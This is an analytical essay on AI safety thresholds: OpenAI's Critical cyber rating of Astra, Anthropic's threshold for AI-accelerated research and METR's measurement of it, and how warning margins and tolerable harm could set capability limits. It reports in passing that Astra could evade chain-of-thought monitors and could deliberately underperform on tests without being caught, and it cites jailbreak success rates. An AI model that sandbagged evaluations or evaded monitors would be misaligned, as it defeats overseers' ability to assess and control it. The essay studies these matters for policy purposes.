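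The words "without human intervention" also mean that testers don't need a control group, as they do in biology uplift trials. They can have the model try to break into a network alone, and they can run the whole attack on machines they own. This threshold is among the easiest to test directly of those that companies have adopted.

However, the Critical threshold doesn't cover models that still need human help during an attack. For example, a model that needs an expert's help at two points doesn't act "without human intervention", but it could let a small criminal group do the work of a large one. OpenAI's High level covers part of this gap because it applies to models that remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations.

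### Words without numbers

OpenAI attached no numbers to "many" or "hardened," so a tester who broke into four of ten systems could argue either that the threshold had been reached or that it had not. Human experts' difficulty ratings also may not match how difficult a task is for a model. In the FrontierCyber results, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones.

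A regulator could make "many" precise by publishing a long list of critical systems, setting the limit at a quarter of them, and drawing 20 at random for each test. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that its model can break into less than a quarter of the list, the model may break into at most one of the 20. After one success, the true share could be as high as 22%, but a second would raise that bound to 28%, which is over the limit. The choice of a quarter would still be a judgment about how much harm to accept, but everyone could see it and argue about it.

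The definition also needs a spending limit. OpenAI's wording doesn't distinguish a model that finds one flaw using $10 million of computing from a model that does it for $100. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the British network was $168, which almost any criminal could afford. With a limit of, say, $1,000 per system, testers would know when they may stop, and it would be clear which attackers the threshold is meant to cover.

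### Targets that move

"Hardened" will mean something different in a few years, because defenders use AI too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. If this continues, a model exactly as capable as Astra might be unable to break into a well-defended system in 2028, and would then fall below the Critical threshold.

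A threshold tied to real targets should move when those targets become more secure, because the same model is then less dangerous. This differs from circular calibration, in which the threshold rises with the best model's test score, even though progress in AI would have moved the line in both cases.

The danger is that only the best-defended systems will improve. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that installs updates a year late also gains little from a patch released today. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of them used new weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining widely available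 hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Astra was also released in September, but none of the attacks the agency describes would require a Critical model. The harm now appearing comes from less advanced capabilities used against weaker targets, which this threshold was never meant to cover.

A regulator could keep two sets of test systems. One would contain current versions of important software, including the versions that hospitals and small firms run, to show how dangerous a model is today. The other would preserve software as it stood on a fixed date, so that testers could compare models from different years. The preserved set will lose some value as its flaws become public and enter training data, which is why OpenAI needed newer flaws for its second test. Running an older model on both the old and new tests would help show whether the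 new test is harder.

### The company as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, judged the results, decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and set the release date. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations that management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised audits by qualified, independent third parties. Under the 2025 version, it brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

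OpenAI admitted that it had reached the threshold, even though this meant delays and extra computing (it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers). That counts in the company's favour, though a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. The British results later supported the rating, so there is little reason to think that OpenAI misjudged Astra's abilities.

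Outsiders have much less evidence for judging whether the safeguards were sufficient. In tests that tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automated filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be lower. But *Path to Astra* does not state what figure would have been too high.

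One of those layers may also be weakening. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules in ordinary tests. A regulator could leave the first round of capability tests to the developer, which knows the model best, but should be more reluctant to let the developer decide whether its own safeguards are adequate.

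### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Twenty-five days passed between OpenAI's first warning and its final judgment. That is quick for a scientific assessment, but AI also changes quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 13% in 25 days. The average hides sudden jumps, however. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest network and Astra always did, so that test by itself would have given no warning.

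The High level gave a better warning, because OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before it raised the alarm about Astra. Yet in August it still had to move many research projects into more secure environments, and a significant number were still paused on the 18th. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in August 2026 it again promised to revise it. An early-warning threshold is useful only if somebody uses the time to prepare for the next level. A regulator could require a developer whose model reaches High to finish the safeguards for Critical by a fixed date.

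"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must use the stronger safeguards until there is good evidence that a model doesn't need them. This suits capability tests because success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that fails to break into a network might still succeed with better tools or more attempts, so OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI also found that, when testers pushed it to, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Ruling out a dangerous ability will therefore require evidence that the model didn't underperform on purpose.

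Two earlier decisions about biology followed the same logic. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a tier that strengthens security for the model's weights and adds filters to block help with weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed these protections, though it had not established that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards that June, as its models approached the threshold.

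Later evidence has not settled whether either model needed the extra protection. Even the large laboratory trial that summer was too small to rule out a substantial benefit to novices, and computer-based tests suggested there was one. The safeguards may have come earlier than necessary, at least for novices working in a laboratory. That wouldn't make them a mistake, because a company can loosen a filter later but can't take back instructions its model has given to someone planning an attack. The case for acting early on Astra is stronger, since both OpenAI's further tests and the British results supported the first warning.

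### Which parts of precaution carry over

Provisional action works well for AI too. OpenAI could pause training in August and restart it weeks later, losing time and money but nothing permanent. But it did not say on 7 August which test result would have cleared Astra or when it would decide. Without a stated test result and a decision date, a provisional measure can last for decades, as Europe's limit for pesticides in water has. A regulator should ask for both at the start.

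The burden of proof carries over too, provided that specific evidence triggers it. Nobody can rule out every ability of any model, so if being unable to rule one out were enough, regulators could restrict all models. OpenAI had strong preliminary results and expert opinion, which are closer to the scientific support that European courts demand than to a bare possibility.

A limit of zero would not suit cyber capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol already solved about one in six of the challenges that asked for new flaws in real systems, so a ban on any such ability would have covered a model that OpenAI rated below Critical and taken a useful tool away from defenders. People gain nothing from atrazine in their drinking water, but software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, and OpenAI was reporting Astra's two discoveries to the people who maintain the software. OpenAI acknowledged that even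 its narrower restrictions would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A regulator therefore has to choose a permitted level of cyber capability above zero and decide who may use a model that exceeds it.

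## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research: measuring against a past rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is reached when AI progress runs at twice the pace it had before AI did much of the research. Anthropic measures speed because nobody can test for this danger as directly as OpenAI could test for hacking ability, by letting a model attack a computer network and seeing whether it broke in. Most of the harm from faster research would be indirect, because it brings other dangerous capabilities sooner and leaves less time to build safeguards against them.

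On 10 November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It had reworded the definition twice since February, and outside evaluators had just spent eleven weeks there trying to measure the pace of progress.

### How the definition changed

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out the lower level, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks later it dropped that level, and it has since reworded the higher one.

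| Policy version | What must happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model becomes able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace before significant AI help |

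To reach the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. Anthropic would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

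In a footnote, Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Its example uses effective compute, a single measure that combines extra computing power and better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, defines effective compute as the extra compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older algorithms. If compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so a doubled rate means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Researchers who work twice as fast won't necessarily achieve this, because twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

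Anthropic made the April change because readers could take the wording of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. It called the change a clarification, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also dropped the dates 2018 and 2024. Anyone can look up what AI could do in those years, but there is no record of how fast AI would be improving today without help from AI.

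In July, Anthropic changed the threshold to exclude a case that the April wording had covered by accident. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI's help kept it constant. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, even though progress was no faster than before. Anthropic didn't want to count this case because it designed the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still.

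That reasoning holds if the slowdown is permanent. But if a temporary chip shortage caused it, the pace could double as soon as the shortage ended, and the July wording would have given no warning. Anthropic also replaced "could lead to even greater acceleration" with "seems likely to". Both edits made the threshold harder to reach, and they came five weeks before the company reported that it was getting close to it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

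### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

METR (2026) had already argued that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

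In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude, its AI, was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the danger from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

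Anthropic was less sure in the private version that it gave METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because no measurement of research speed can distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet Anthropic told the public only that the figure was below two.

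In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to lie below the danger level.

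METR published its own measurement the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

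METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Models and method | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
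| All developers' models | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because Anthropic didn't specify whose AI progress its definition refers to. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

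Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with access to that evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

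The public data fit more than one explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and suggested that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump might never recur, but the faster growth could continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue there was just a jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

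At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models, although it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. A company can therefore declare the threshold met even if it finds that no current model has doubled the pace.

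The declaration doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything, which makes it easier for the company to admit that it has reached the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that at this threshold it now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. One goal is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. An outside reviewer must also examine any risk report that covers such models if Anthropic has redacted important parts of the public version. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads every competitor.

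### Baseline years that already included AI help

A regulator can use a past rate of progress as a baseline only if AI was not already speeding up research during that period. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. About half of METR's baseline period therefore falls after the climb began.

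Even a little AI help during the baseline period could change whether the threshold counts as crossed. If AI had already made progress 10% faster, on average, during those months, a pace 1.9 times the baseline would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1, times the pace without AI. EFSA's panel had the same problem with children in the Faroe Islands, where even the least exposed had PFAS in their blood.

The original baseline of 2018 to 2024 included less AI help, but it has other problems. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so a comparison with 2018 has to use other companies' models. Progress may also have been slower in those years for reasons unrelated to AI help, such as smaller budgets, which would make a later doubling easier to reach.

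Under the current wording, Anthropic has to decide when AI's contributions became "significant". If it moved that date from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, the baseline would include faster progress and the threshold would rise. A regulator should fix the dates and publish the baseline as a number, so that everyone can compare current progress with the threshold. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives a baseline of roughly 15 points a year, so the threshold would be about 30, just above the recent trend.

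The scale also has to stay the same. If models score almost 100% on the old tests, evaluators must add harder ones, and a point on the extended index may no longer represent the same amount of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. As with cyber tests, running older models on each new version would show how scores on the old and new scales correspond.

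### A pace nobody can observe

To attribute a doubling to AI, evaluators have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That doesn't establish that AI was the cause, and METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

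METR's central figures, taken literally, don't quite meet Anthropic's definition. If the historical pace is 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for other cases shows how much the result depends on the comparison. The April definition required a yes only in the third column, while the July definition requires a yes in both.

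| Current pace | Pace without AI | Twice the pace without AI? | Twice the historical pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (AI offsets a slowdown) | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 2.0 (AI causes 80% of the increase) | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| 2.0 (AI causes all of the increase) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.4 (other causes add 0.2) | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |

Cotra summarizes the threshold using only the historical comparison, which helps explain why she considers it crossed. A pace of 2.4 is also well within METR's range, so the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was below the threshold either. Two careful readers can reach opposite verdicts from the same data, which is a flaw in a rule meant to trigger safeguards.

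Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work won't establish whether research has accelerated enough to meet the threshold. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an early-2025 trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Today's models are far more capable, but people may still judge their own speed just as poorly.

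Output figures are misleading too. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding takes up half the time on a project and AI makes only the coding eight times faster, the project still takes about 56% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/8), so it goes less than twice as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model to infer researchers' real speed-up from their code output, but others at METR disagree with it.

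An experiment would provide better evidence. A company could randomly assign some research teams to use last year's models for a month while the others used the newest ones. This would measure the speed of individual projects rather than of AI progress as a whole, and the company would lose some work. But it would replace part of the guess with a measurement, and a regulator could require it long before the pace had doubled.

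### Why acceleration shows up late

A model that is good at research raises the pace measured by the index only after a delay. Researchers first have to start using it, apply the results in a new training run, and then finish and test the next model.

Evaluators also need time to see a trend, which adds a further delay. Suppose the true pace doubles on 1 January, and an evaluator compares progress over the past twelve months with the historical pace. At the end of March, those twelve months include nine at the old pace and three at the new one, so the measured increase is only 25%. It reaches 50% at the end of June and 100% only at the end of December. A shorter period would reveal the change sooner, but it would include fewer models, making the estimate noisier.

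The assessment also takes time. METR published its finding about the July models almost four months after the date it was assessing. If the pace had doubled, AI made nearly eight months' worth of progress at the earlier rate in the meantime.

The words "or expect" remove much of this delay, because they let Anthropic declare the threshold met when an unfinished model looks likely to double the pace of progress, without waiting for the scores. That is the right way to design a trigger when the danger is having too little time.

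Relying on an expectation also makes the threshold much harder to verify. Anyone with the scores can recalculate a trend, but an expectation depends on unreleased models, internal forecasts and judgement. Anthropic doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be, or how soon. A company could declare the threshold met early to impress investors, or delay the declaration to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders would struggle to show that it was wrong. Anthropic made its declaration in a document for prospective shareholders, where false statements carry legal penalties. Those penalties give it some reason to be accurate, but securities law protects investors rather than the public.

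Honest forecasts can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. In the biology laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. A regulator can't assume that experts will err on the side of caution.

Regulators could keep the expectation and make it easier to check. Every three months, a developer would give the regulator its probability that progress will reach twice the published baseline within six months. The threshold might be 25%. Later measurements would show whether the forecasts were accurate, and a developer that repeatedly underestimated acceleration would get a lower threshold. The regulator could also read what Anthropic redacted, since the reason for hiding it from competitors doesn't apply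 to an official bound to secrecy.

### How far below the danger level a warning belongs

A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. How much time they get depends on how fast capability grows and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight. The capability will double twice while people build them, so it will be four times as great when they finish. The warning line must therefore sit at a quarter of the danger level:

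warning level = danger level / 2^(months needed / doubling time in months)

Regulators need to measure the capability in a unit that can meaningfully double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If the danger begins at tasks that take a person 40 hours, the warning should come at 10 hours, two doublings earlier. A percentage score on a test doesn't work, because a model that scores 60% can't double its score.

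The months needed include the interval between tests as well as construction, because a model can cross the warning line the day after a test. If a company tests every four months, the total rises from eight months to twelve, and the warning line drops to an eighth of the danger level.

| Doubling time | Months needed | Growth in that time | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 4-fold | 1/4 of the danger level |
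| 4 months | 12 | 8-fold | 1/8 |
| 2 months | 8 | 16-fold | 1/16 |
| 2 months | 12 | 64-fold | 1/64 |

The lower half of the table shows why AI-accelerated research should have its own threshold. If the pace of progress doubles, a capability that used to double every four months doubles every two. A warning line set at a quarter of the danger level then gives four months' notice instead of eight. A regulator who learns that research has accelerated should therefore recalculate the warning lines for all capabilities, including biology and cyberattacks.

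The research threshold needs its own early warning, and Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements. But a warning at, say, a 25% increase in pace would be hard to use, because METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Signs that appear earlier in the process would work better, such as the share of experiments that AI designs and runs without help, or the results of randomised trials on research teams.

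### The margins companies have used

Anthropic once had an explicit safety margin. Under its 2023 policy, it tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed would stay below the danger level even if effective compute grew sixfold. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, a factor of 1.5 would remain.

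Anthropic found this difficult. It finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. It also replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results.

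The longer interval looks riskier now. At the pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows threefold in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. At double that pace, it grows ninefold in six months, which exceeds the buffer, but only threefold in three months, so the original interval and buffer would still have worked together. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the report may describe the models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research, but that deadline doesn't start until Anthropic notices the increase.

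OpenAI's margin for cyberattacks was even smaller. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grew by a factor of about 2.4 in the six months between OpenAI's first High rating and its warning about Astra. That margin was too small for the preparation OpenAI had done.

Anthropic gave up a fixed buffer on the grounds that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how large it should be. Toxicologists seldom know exactly how much more sensitive people are than rats, but they treat that uncertainty as a reason to have a margin and divide the dose by 100. An imprecise buffer can be too large or too small, but having no buffer is the same as dividing by one.

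A toxicologist's safety factor only has to cover gaps in the data, because a chemical doesn't become more toxic while regulators prepare. An AI safety factor must also cover growth in AI capabilities during that time, and the two parts multiply. If growth requires a factor of 4, and testers may be underestimating a model's ability by a factor of 3, the warning line should be at a twelfth of the danger level. Developers could justify a smaller factor with better evidence, as toxicologists do when they measure a chemical in an animal's blood. For example, a drill could show that the safeguards take four months to put in place rather than eight, and outside testers could show how much ability the company's own tests had missed.

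If a calculation like this puts the warning line below what today's models can do, the regulator should start preparing at once rather than raise the line.

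## Working back from tolerable harm to a capability limit

A warning line at a quarter of the danger level is useful only if the danger level is well chosen. OpenAI described its level in words, and neither Amazon's 10% nor the Berkeley group's 25 points was based on a stated amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from harm. Someone, ideally a regulator, would first state how much harm is tolerable. Experts would then estimate how capable a model would have to be to cause more harm than that, and the regulator or company would set the capability threshold at that point.

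### Why start with harm

Koessler and colleagues point out that a capability threshold can be too strict if it ignores how likely harm is, since attackers may have no access to the model or may face good defences. Thresholds can also be inconsistent across dangers. Suppose a company's biology threshold allows one expected death a year and its cyber threshold allows a hundred. The company should probably move some of its safety budget from biology to cyber, but nobody will notice the mismatch while both thresholds describe only abilities. Limits on harm would make it visible, because they can use the same unit for every danger.

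A limit on harm also lasts longer than a list of safeguards. The regulator doesn't have to know which filter or security measure will work best in three years, because the company has to find one that keeps the risk below the limit. Setting the limit early is normal practice in other fields. According to Ziosi and colleagues, standard risk management sets the acceptable level of risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

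Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They would use the risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capability tests. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to work out which safety measures power plants need. If an AI model's estimated risk exceeded the threshold, the company could still have to notify the regulator or run deeper tests, for example.

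### What other industries tolerate

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours equals one every 114,155 years of continuous flight, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Engineers can credibly estimate such a rare risk because they can test each part many times and combine the results. The risk of a terrorist attack is harder to estimate because terrorists look for the weakest part of a defence and change their plans when they find it.

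British nuclear regulation uses two limits. If a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement, with a halt above the upper limit and a duty to keep improving safeguards between the two.

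Existing numerical risk limits are hard to apply to AI. Many regulators cap the risk to any one person at 1 in a million a year. Applied to all 8 billion people, that cap would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, as many as a 0.8% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million. Limits on large accidents are far stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

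The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on accident frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Extended to a million deaths, that rule would allow one accident in a thousand trillion years, and nobody could show that an AI model met such a limit.

These figures also differ in scope. A limit for one tunnel or reactor doesn't cover a whole industry, and people can use an AI model anywhere in the world. An AI regulator can use other industries' figures to check whether its own number is wildly out of line, but it has to choose that number itself.

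### From a tolerable harm to a permitted uplift

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government decides to tolerate 5 extra catastrophes per 10,000 years from AI-assisted attacks. Attackers make 10 serious attempts a year, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. Without AI, then, attackers would cause an average of 10 catastrophes per 10,000 years. The government will tolerate 15, so AI can multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 1.5.

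As a formula:

permitted uplift = 1 + allowance / (attempts per year × chance of success without AI)

Uplift here means the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. The maximum tolerable uplift depends heavily on how many people are trying to cause harm.

| Attempts a year | Catastrophes per 10,000 years without AI | With the allowance | Permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6-fold |
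| 10 | 10 | 15 | 1.5-fold |
| 100 | 100 | 105 | 1.05-fold |

When attacks are already common, even a small proportional increase means many more attacks. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They therefore want limits on the absolute increase in risk.

The table also shows why a laboratory trial can't establish whether a model is safe enough. The results of the largest trial so far were compatible with AI multiplying novices' success by as much as 2.6. If real attackers gained that much, the models in the trial would be within the limit at one attempt a year but well over it at ten.

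A regulator can't tell from history which row is correct. Even in the last row, with 100 attempts and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe is 61%. Intelligence agencies may know more, since they investigate the people who make such attempts. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know about attackers and society's weak points. A company that does this calculation alone therefore has to guess the number of attempts, which is the input that matters most.

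The choice of allowance matters just as much. If the government adopted the loosest limit in the survey, 1 in a million a year, the permitted uplift with ten attempts would be 1.001-fold. That would rule out almost any useful biology model, and no trial could check whether a developer complied. A government that allows such models is probably accepting more risk than regulators in the surveyed industries would, and it should say so.

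### Extra attackers and imperfect safeguards

The example assumes that AI changes only an attacker's chance of success. AI could also encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from 10 to 12 a year, the permitted uplift would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. If they rose to 15, the extra attempts alone would bring expected harm to the tolerable limit, so the model could not be allowed to raise an attacker's chance of success at all.

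Safeguards work in the other direction. Suppose a company's filters stop nine out of ten attackers from getting any help, and the tenth gets the model's full help. A model that raises a successful user's chances 6-fold then raises the average only 1.5-fold:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5

If half the attackers got past the filters, the model could give each of them up to a 2-fold uplift and stay within the 1.5-fold limit. So one limit on harm produces a series of capability thresholds, each tied to a given strength of safeguard. A developer could deploy a more capable model if it could demonstrate better filters. If it published the weights, attackers could remove the filters, so the model would have to meet the 1.5-fold limit without them.

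The regulator still has to turn the permitted uplift into something that testers can measure. If an attack has ten independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing them all is about 1 in 10,000, as in the example. That overall chance rises 1.5-fold if the chance at every step rises from 40% to just under 42%. Testers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to confirm a difference that small at even one step.

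A large improvement at one step is easier to detect and just as dangerous. If AI raised one step from 40% to 65% and left the other nine alone, the attack would become 1.6 times as likely to succeed. That exceeds the limit, even though the rise is only the 25 points that the Berkeley group proposed as intolerable. Regulators should therefore look for the steps where most attackers fail and test AI most thoroughly on those. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends much the same for safeguards. If a single capability makes a whole route to harm possible, companies can concentrate their defences on it.

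### Dividing the allowance among developers

An allowance of 5 catastrophes per 10,000 years covers all AI models together. If five developers each used all of it, the total could reach 25 per 10,000 years. For the same reason, the WHO allots only a fifth of the tolerable intake of atrazine to drinking water and leaves the rest for food and other sources.

If an AI regulator divided the allowance equally among five developers, each could add 1 catastrophe per 10,000 years. With ten attempts a year, the permitted uplift for each would fall from 1.5-fold to 1.1-fold. This limit would be too strict if every attacker used only the most helpful model, because four slightly worse models would add nothing. It would be slightly too lax if attackers could combine all five models and multiply their effects, because the total uplift would be about 1.6-fold (1.1 to the fifth power). Equal shares are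 a reasonable starting point between these cases, and regulators could adjust them given evidence of how attackers use several models.

The shares have to belong to developers rather than models, because otherwise a company could get a second share by releasing a second model. The regulator should also keep some of the allowance in reserve for companies that don't exist yet. Published weights would permanently use up their share. With fixed shares, a company's limit would no longer depend on what its rivals release.

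The same allowance may have to cover several kinds of danger. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. Under the new rule, a company can accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from toxic gas. An AI regulator could let developers trade biological risk against cyber risk, but only if it trusted both estimates. Until it does, separate limits are safer, because they stop developers from using an optimistic guess about one danger to justify a known increase in another.

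### What a quantitative risk model contains

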